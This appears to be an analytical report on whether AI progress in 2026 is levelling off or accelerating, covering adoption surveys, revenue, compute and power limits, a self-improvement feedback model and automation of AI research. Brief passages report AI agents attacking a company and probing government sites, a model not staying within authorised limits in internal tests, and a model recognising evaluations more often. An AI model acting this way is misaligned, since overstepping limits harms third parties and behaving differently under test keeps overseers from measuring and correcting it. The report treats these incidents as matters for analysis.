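Adoption could also level off while use keeps growing, much as a benchmark score can level off while ability keeps rising. A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI once a fortnight or runs most of its business on it. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Use could therefore still grow a lot even if every firm had adopted AI.

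### Wider use without wider profit

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect from AI. Nine in ten executives reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

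McKinsey's flat share measures how many companies gain from AI, not how much they gain, so it would stay at 37% if those companies doubled their gains and no others gained anything. Many agent projects are also too new to have paid for themselves. Still, both surveys fit Gartner's account of a technology that spreads faster than its returns grow.

### From a trough to a plateau

Improvement in AI models has not slowed since the summer of 2025, so disillusionment was not a sign that capability was levelling off. In August 2025, GPT-5 had the longest time horizon, about three and a half hours on METR's enlarged suite. By the autumn of 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra were completing tasks of about 40 hours on the newest suite. The change of suite is very unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase. The ECI also rose over the same period.

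One such case refutes the rule that a trough implies a plateau. It doesn't show that a trough is a sign of progress, and a future trough could still coincide with a real slowdown.

A sceptic could reply that the 50% time horizon doesn't capture the reliability buyers need. A business may need an AI system to succeed 99 times in 100, and METR can't measure horizons at that level reliably. Even the 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% one, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Reliability could in principle stall while the 50% horizon kept growing, and disappointed customers might notice first. This is a good reason to measure reliability directly. Gartner's complaints about reliability don't show that it has stalled, because they could equally come from companies giving AI harder and riskier work.

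Spending shows no sign of falling either. In January, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 44% in 2026. Gartner (2026) raised this to 47% in May, and TechCentral.ie reports a later forecast of 49.5%. Gartner (2026) expected spending on generative models alone to grow by 117%. Gartner considers this growth compatible with the trough, during which it expects businesses to get AI mostly as a feature of software they already buy. Gartner (2025) noted that such features had become "ubiquitous" and made software more expensive.

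### From revenue to a takeoff

The opposite inference starts from the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports usually annualise this revenue, scaling up recent sales to a full year, for instance by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Later press reports put OpenAI's figure above $40 billion in August (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026) and near $70 billion in September (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

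| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | finance chief |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | near $70 billion | unnamed sources, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | one unnamed source, unconfirmed |

Even taken at face value, these numbers don't clearly show that OpenAI's revenue growth is speeding up. If the first two figures refer to the end of each year, revenue grew about 3.3-fold in 2025, then at about 3.1-fold a year until the August report. Only the September figure implies an acceleration, to about 5.4-fold a year. But it would also mean that revenue rose by up to 75% in less than seven weeks, so the August and September reports may well have counted different things.

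Anthropic grew faster. Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. An annualised rate of 80-fold means revenue roughly tripled within the quarter.

The reported totals are also hard to reconcile with Gartner's market estimates. Together the two companies would earn more than $105 billion a year, but in July Gartner forecast only $64 billion for all spending on AI models and platforms in 2026. Part of the gap must arise because the companies' total is based on recent months, while Gartner's forecast covers a whole year of rapid growth. Gartner may also count subscriptions to assistants such as ChatGPT elsewhere, since its later forecast lists AI agents and assistants separately.

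Revenue could triple without any takeoff in capability. Revenue depends on the number of customers, how much they use the product and what they pay, and all three can rise quickly after a modest improvement. Suppose a thousand companies will buy an AI system only if it handles at least 95% of their customer queries correctly. If the system improves from 94% to 96%, it goes from no customers to a thousand. Customers may also take a year or more to discover what an existing system can do, in which case revenue reflects past progress.

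Sales to banks or law firms could help cause a takeoff by paying for more computing power, but evidence of a takeoff would have to come from AI capability itself or from the AI companies' research.

AI progress could level off if companies ran out of money for new models. That is less likely if customers are paying them several times as much as a year ago, provided that the revenue covers enough of their costs.

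### When disappointment could slow capability

Disappointment could slow progress in AI capabilities by reducing funding for computing power and research. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026*, an opinion article, warns that companies are losing patience and that agents could be set back years if they don't deliver returns soon. It cites the AI winters as a precedent.

Technology suppliers and the largest cloud companies, rather than the disappointed customers, are so far paying for most of the expansion. In May, Gartner forecast that AI spending would total $2.59 trillion in 2026, most of it by these companies, and said ordinary businesses had "yet to flex" their spending potential. Models and platforms account for $64 billion, about 2.5% of the total. If businesses cancelled many of their AI projects, the direct loss would be small compared with what the technology companies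 are spending.

The indirect loss could be much larger, because those companies expect customers to eventually pay for what they are building. If cancelled projects led to missed revenue targets, investors and lenders might refuse to finance the next round of data centres. AI developers would then have to train fewer or smaller models and run fewer experiments. In February, Gartner (2026) noted concerns about an AI bubble but found that infrastructure spending was still growing rapidly.

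A loss of funding would probably do more damage now than in the earlier AI winters. A few researchers could keep improving neural networks through those years because the work was cheap. The leading models of 2026 depend on enormous data centres, which no university department could afford to run. Any slowdown would take time to appear, though, since companies would still have the chips and buildings they had already paid for.

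## Limits and feedback that would slow or speed AI progress

Besides money for data centres, AI companies need chips, electricity, training data and new ideas, and a shortage of any of these could slow progress. But AI systems now do part of the research that improves their successors, which could speed progress up.

### How fast the inputs grow

Forecasters usually multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute is needed to reach a given ability. If efficiency triples, the same ability takes a third of the calculations.

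*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimates how fast each part has grown (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, collects estimates from other researchers (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | Genewein and colleagues |
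| Investment in computing hardware | 2.5-fold | Genewein and colleagues |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | both |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold, with estimates up to 10-fold | both |

Companies have published little about the compute behind models released since 2024, so the figures for training runs mostly describe older models.

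If training runs grow fourfold a year while the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chip capacity grows about 1.2-fold a year. That could continue for years, though not forever. Companies could also make their largest runs bigger by running fewer experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so it could have made its largest runs several times bigger without buying more chips.

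### When money, power and data might run short

Capital is the easiest limit to put a date on. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of this is for AI. If this spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $7.1 trillion in 2030, about 6% of the world's present economic output of roughly $120 trillion. At the 2.5-fold annual rate in the table, it would reach $28 trillion, nearly a quarter of present world output. The 2.5-fold rate therefore almost certainly has to fall before 2030 unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

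AI companies can postpone this limit by using their revenue to buy more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this speed-up occurred because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, not customers, still finance most of the companies' spending, so investors' expectations matter as much as sales.

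Electricity could become the limit sooner in particular places. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the energy needed per calculation falls as fast as the price per calculation has, power demand would still grow 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a site that started at the size of Colossus 2 would need about 10 gigawatts by 2029. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

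Nobody outside the AI companies has a good measure of how fast training data is growing, and researchers disagree about how much that growth matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data.

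*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things requires practice, that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things, and that simulations can't fill the gap. If this is right, progress could level off in fields such as management or medicine while continuing in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

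Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, but that today's approach may equally well reach its natural limits by then.

### Slower inputs and hard limits

Progress can slow because companies add less compute, or because each addition achieves less. Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to separate these. Across past models, ECI scores rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, then

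ECI points per year = 6.5 × (ln T + ln E)

where T and E are the factors by which training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow in a year. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points.

When growth in inputs slows, T or E falls and the 6.5 stays the same. A hard limit, such as a ceiling on what current methods can learn, would reduce the 6.5 itself, so each tenfold increase in effective compute would add fewer points than the last. The next table shows only the slowdown from inputs, and converts ECI points into time horizons using Epoch AI's figure of about 5 points per doubling.

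| Scenario | ECI points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 16 | 3.7 months |
| Spending stays flat, hardware improves 1.5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 10 | 6 months |
| Compute stays fixed, efficiency 3-fold | 7 | 8 months |
| Compute stays fixed, efficiency 1.5-fold | 2.6 | 23 months |

The top row comes close to the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's newest suite. That agreement is partly built in, because researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from the gains in ability that compute can't explain. Still, the table suggests that if spending stopped growing, progress would slow to a doubling about every six months, close to the seven months of METR's original trend, but wouldn't level off.

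The bottom row covers the case where algorithms improve more slowly when compute stops growing. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, report that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this idea, algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, so ability would eventually stop rising if compute stopped growing. Another explanation for the gap is that researchers expected large training runs and looked for methods suited to them. In that case, they might find different improvements if compute stopped growing.

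The formula also shows that whether scaling has diminishing returns depends on how progress is measured. Each extra ECI point takes more compute than the last. But a tenfold rise in effective compute doubles the time horizon three times, making it eight times as long, so the time horizon has grown almost in proportion to effective compute.

### The research feedback model

A simple model shows when AI research done by AI would lead to a takeoff. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and S the total research effort so far, with both starting at 1. Suppose that

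A = S^r

so that doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. A small r means that good ideas quickly become harder to find. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows at a speed proportional to A.

To double A, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, while the AI researchers supply it twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

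2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 3.6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Third | 3.2 | 4 | 7.2 |
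| Fourth | 2.8 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 4 | 13.1 |
| Sixth | 2.2 | 4 | 17.7 |

So fully automated research is not enough for a takeoff. With r = 1.2, all the doubling times together add up to about 37 months, so efficiency would be infinite by then. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings alone take more than three years.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which gives r = 1, the boundary value. They call their calibration very rough, and small errors in either growth rate would push r above or below 1.

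### Human and compute bottlenecks

The model assumes that AI researchers can do all the research work. If people must still do a tenth of it, research can't run more than ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however fast the AI systems become. As research speed approaches this limit, S grows at a nearly constant rate, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. Even with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% longer than the one before.

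Limited compute for experiments can have a similar effect. If research effort depends equally on labour and experimental compute, doubling one without the other raises effort by a factor of √2. If AI labour then grows in proportion to A while experimental compute stays fixed, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 12.7 months after five doublings, instead of falling to 2.2 months. Under these assumptions, a takeoff would require an r above 2.

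This result depends on how well clever ideas can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which helps much more if small experiments are informative than if new ideas have to be tested at full scale.

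Doubling the number of AI agents doing research may not double the amount of research they produce. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. He acknowledges that few experiments have tested this so far.

A takeoff could also start and then end, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that use the same amount of compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have natural limits. If the code that runs on chips already achieves 50% of the hardware's potential, research can at most double its performance.

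Progress would then follow an S-curve, with doublings that get shorter for a while and then longer. Genewein and colleagues expect this of any hyperbolic growth in a finite system, but they say nobody knows when the limits on automated AI research would start to matter. The curve could still flatten far above human ability.

### Measuring the feedback now

AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI raises research effort. In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or compute if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. The threshold is about 15% because multiplying efficiency by e adds 6.5 points, and 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

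Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 ECI points lower and came out when AI's benefit to engineers was doubtful. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

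They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the real feedback weaker still. But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below their estimate of the actual effect. Tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model, though, because combined with fourfold growth in compute, it would have raised the ECI by about 24 points a year, and Epoch AI measured 14 to 15. In METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors wrote that they "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration.

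Other evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. The measures differ in what they count and in who did the counting.

| What it measures | Who measured it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models | OpenAI, from internal records | 100 times higher in July 2026 than six months earlier |
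| Code per Anthropic engineer | Anthropic, from internal records | about 8 times the level before coding agents |
| Output of Anthropic staff | Anthropic, survey of 130 employees in March 2026 | median of 4 times |
| Value of technical workers' output | METR, survey in early 2026 | median of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | METR, informal staff polls and interviews | about 12 times |
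| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier pace |

Anthropic published the figures in the top row, its R&D Automation Index, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". The index measures how much of the work AI has taken over, not how much faster the work gets done. A company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and gain little if people then spent their time checking the results.

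OpenAI's 100-fold increase also measures effort. It indicates that the company considers AI labour worth paying for, but the share may have started near zero. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

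Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, The Decoder reports. METR (2026) tried to estimate the gain for researchers. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and everything else takes as long as before, eight times as much code makes the researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain is 2.3 to 2.7 times. It would be lower still if the code is wordier than before.

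Surveys have their own problems. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but a smaller increase in the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls, so it deserves at least as much doubt.

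### Has the pace at Anthropic doubled?

Capability growth is the most direct measure of acceleration, and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI shows that it has clearly sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the pace since October 2025 as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

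METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence for this because Anthropic withheld information that could help competitors go faster.

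Anthropic has been more cautious in public. In an August document, it acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold.

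Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Her argument goes in steps:

- Algorithms contribute only part of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to speed up about 2.5 to 3 times to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times.
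- Research labour is only one input to new algorithms. If experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain needed today is larger than it was at the start, perhaps 10 times.

She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The match only weakly supports her estimate, because the range in her second step alone spans more than a factor of two and the staff figure is informal. The answer could be quite different if she did not assume that labour and experiments matter equally.

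A doubled pace of progress doesn't have to compound, though Cotra warns that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. With r = 1 and feedback of 9% per ECI point, the feedback is 56% as strong as it would need to be for self-sustaining acceleration. If staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, each gain in efficiency produces a further 56% of itself, then 56% of that, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original algorithmic progress. If training compute still grows fourfold a year, overall progress would eventually settle at about 1.6 times its old pace.

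This lies within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, so METR's finding fits both the start of a takeoff and a one-time shift to a faster but steady trend. To show that the feedback is self-sustaining, researchers would need evidence that the pace is still rising after accounting for growth in staff and compute.

### The case for slowing

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that less than doubling its strength would be enough. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith summarises Naam's premises: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI adds less speed than the last, further progress needs exponentially more money and compute,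 and AI progress had not yet accelerated.

METR's report has since undermined the last premise, at least for Anthropic, but the other premises don't depend on that one. In November, Naam added that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time had grown much more slowly than popular forecasts imply. This is the best evidence for his view, because these tasks are closer to actual research than a benchmark is. However, four months is a short period, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

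The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also expect diminishing returns. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, r in the feedback model is lower, but this would rule out a takeoff only if r were too low for the strength of the feedback.

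Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" for reasons to do with compute, according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability much less efficiently than pretraining did, and that companies can't keep multiplying their spending on it as they did when that spending was small. He also attributes much of the recent progress to letting models reason for longer, which makes every use more expensive.

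Ord's argument depends only on the cheap increases in compute being nearly exhausted and nothing equally productive replacing them. It doesn't require a ceiling on ability. The second premise is harder to defend, because AI research itself might supply the replacement. His forecast can't be tested before 2027, so the rapid progress of 2026 is not evidence against it.

### The case for acceleration

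Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He argues that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, so progress will speed up unless companies hold back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, for a system that designs its own successor without help, and says this has not happened yet and isn't inevitable.

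For Amodei's conclusion to hold, AI must do a growing share of the work, the remaining human tasks must not become a bottleneck, and returns to research must stay high enough. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

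The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a reason to think it soon will. According to Smith, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became very good, where persistence and skill uncover many overlooked results. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea for a large model may take weeks and thousands of chips.

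A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers extrapolates from existing trends and tentatively suggests that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). That wouldn't require a takeoff, because steady doubling would be enough. If the 50% time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 2,300 hours by June 2028. The 80% horizon, at a sixth to a quarter of that, would be roughly two to three and a half months of full-time work.

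The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues for almost two more years and that success on test tasks carries over to real research. Naam's data from OpenAI directly challenge the second assumption. If both assumptions hold, AI systems could do much longer pieces of research by 2028, which might strengthen the feedback even if it is too weak for a takeoff today.

Forecasters have recently underestimated the acceleration. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This justifies wide error bars, but the next surprise may not be in the same direction.

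### Pauses and withheld models

Companies can also slow AI progress on purpose. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

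In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

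None of these decisions is evidence that AI is reaching a technical limit. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it failed to improve on the previous model.

A pause in training affects the data differently from a withheld release. If progress stopped for three months and then resumed its earlier doubling time of four months, time horizons would stay about 40% below the old trend. A two-week stop would leave them about 8% below it, a gap too small for METR's measurements to detect. The gap could be smaller if the company continued its research during the pause or received new chips to use afterwards.

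When a lab withholds a model, public data understate AI progress. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Including more internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to thezvi. An analyst who saw only public releases would have measured a slower pace and could have mistaken a series of withheld models for a plateau.

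Deliberate slowing could become more important if companies or governments agree on it. Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and TheZvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that such an agreement, or a pause, would lengthen the timelines that forecasters shortened after METR's report. Anyone who fitted an S-curve to the resulting data would be attributing the effect of a policy to the technology itself. The curve's ceiling would probably be too low, and the curve would stop fitting the data once companies resumed training.

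## Indicators that would separate a plateau from a takeoff

Future measurements could settle much of the dispute about where AI is heading, provided analysts decide in advance which results would count against each view.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful only if its expected value differs between a plateau, a steady trend and a takeoff. A new benchmark record doesn't distinguish them, because records would keep falling under a steady trend, under a takeoff and for the first year or two of a slowdown.

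The measure must also be below its maximum to show further progress. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider-specific harness, so that score can't rise any further, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Analysts must also distinguish a change in AI progress from a change in the inputs or the test. A pause in training can look like a plateau, and a new task suite can look like a jump. The models' behaviour is a growing source of error too. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did badly on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, partly because it treated supplier failures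 and customer complaints as traps and took few financial risks. If stronger models behave more cautiously in tests, scores could flatten while ability keeps rising.

The table applies these conditions to six indicators. The expected values are rough.

| Indicator | Plateau | Steady trend | Takeoff | Latest reading | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the time horizon to double | over 8 months and lengthening | about 4 months | under 3 months and shortening | 3.6 months | new task suite, cheating |
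| ECI points a year | under 10 and falling | 14 to 15 | over 20 and rising | 16 to 20, depending on the window | few releases, changes to the index |
| Algorithmic efficiency gain a year | falls towards none | 3- to 6-fold | well above 6-fold and rising | 3- to 6-fold, mostly from older models | unpublished training compute |
| Yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability | no clear prediction | 5- to 13-fold | faster each year | 5- to 13-fold | profit margins, effort settings |
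| Tasks that are hard to check automatically | new models no better than old ones | regular gains | gains catch up with coding and mathematics | mixed, with low absolute quality | judges' standards |
| Research speed with a new model, compared with an older one | about the same | similar gain each time | larger gain each time | 1.8 times, from one pilot | a single, easily checked task |

### The growth-rate plot

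The most direct way to compare the three views is to plot the proportional growth rate against the level reached, instead of plotting the level against time. For a logistic curve, the growth equation gives

y′/y = k − (k/L) · y

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate, plotted against its current level, is a straight line that starts near k and falls to zero at the ceiling L. An exponential gives a flat line at k, and a takeoff gives a rising one. With the 16-hour ceiling used earlier, the logistic rate would be 94% of k at one hour, 50% at eight hours and zero at sixteen.

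The growth-rate plot is also less affected by temporary pauses. A three-month pause lowers the one or two points that span it, and later points return to the old line, whereas on an ordinary chart the pause shifts every later point to the right.

For the ECI, the vertical axis is points per year. Epoch AI publishes the score of each model that set a record on release. The next table uses some of these records, Epoch AI's September score for GPT-6 Astra, and the November score of 173.4 that thezvi reports for Fable 5.2. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same score as Fable 5.2, and the last row uses GPT-6.2 Astra's release date.

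| Model | Released | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 14.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 173.4 | 31 |

The rates in the last column are weak evidence of a takeoff, because each is the difference between two uncertain scores divided by a short time. Choosing other records from the same list can change the rates greatly. From GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, two months later, the ECI rose at only 1.7 points a year, but over the next two months it rose at 27 points a year. The plot would have shown a plateau in October 2025 and a takeoff by December.

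The size of the error is easy to estimate. Epoch AI's 13 records since September 2024 typically lie about 1.2 points from the straight line through them. If s is this scatter and T is the time in years between two records, the rate between them has a standard error of

√2 · s / T

The standard error in the annual rate of improvement is about 6.6 points a year for records three months apart, 3.3 for six months and 1.6 for a full year. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are 75 days apart, so the standard error for that pair is about 8, and the rate of 31 points a year in the table is only about two standard errors above a steady 15.

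Showing that the rate has changed is harder, because it requires estimating two rates. For two adjacent periods of T years each, the standard error of the difference is √6 · s / T. Detecting a rise from 15 to 20 points a year at two standard errors would take nearly 14 months of data on each side of the change. This estimate is optimistic, since scatter around the line does not include errors that affect all the scores together, such as those from a benchmark that favours newer models.

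### How fast the ECI is rising

Fitting a line to all the records uses the data better than comparing pairs of them. Epoch AI used this method and found that the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the data by date instead of by type of model. It found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Separately, Epoch AI estimated a long-run average of 0.6 units a year on the original ability scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 12.4 points on the current index. This is lower than the recent rate, as expected from a single average over slow and fast years.

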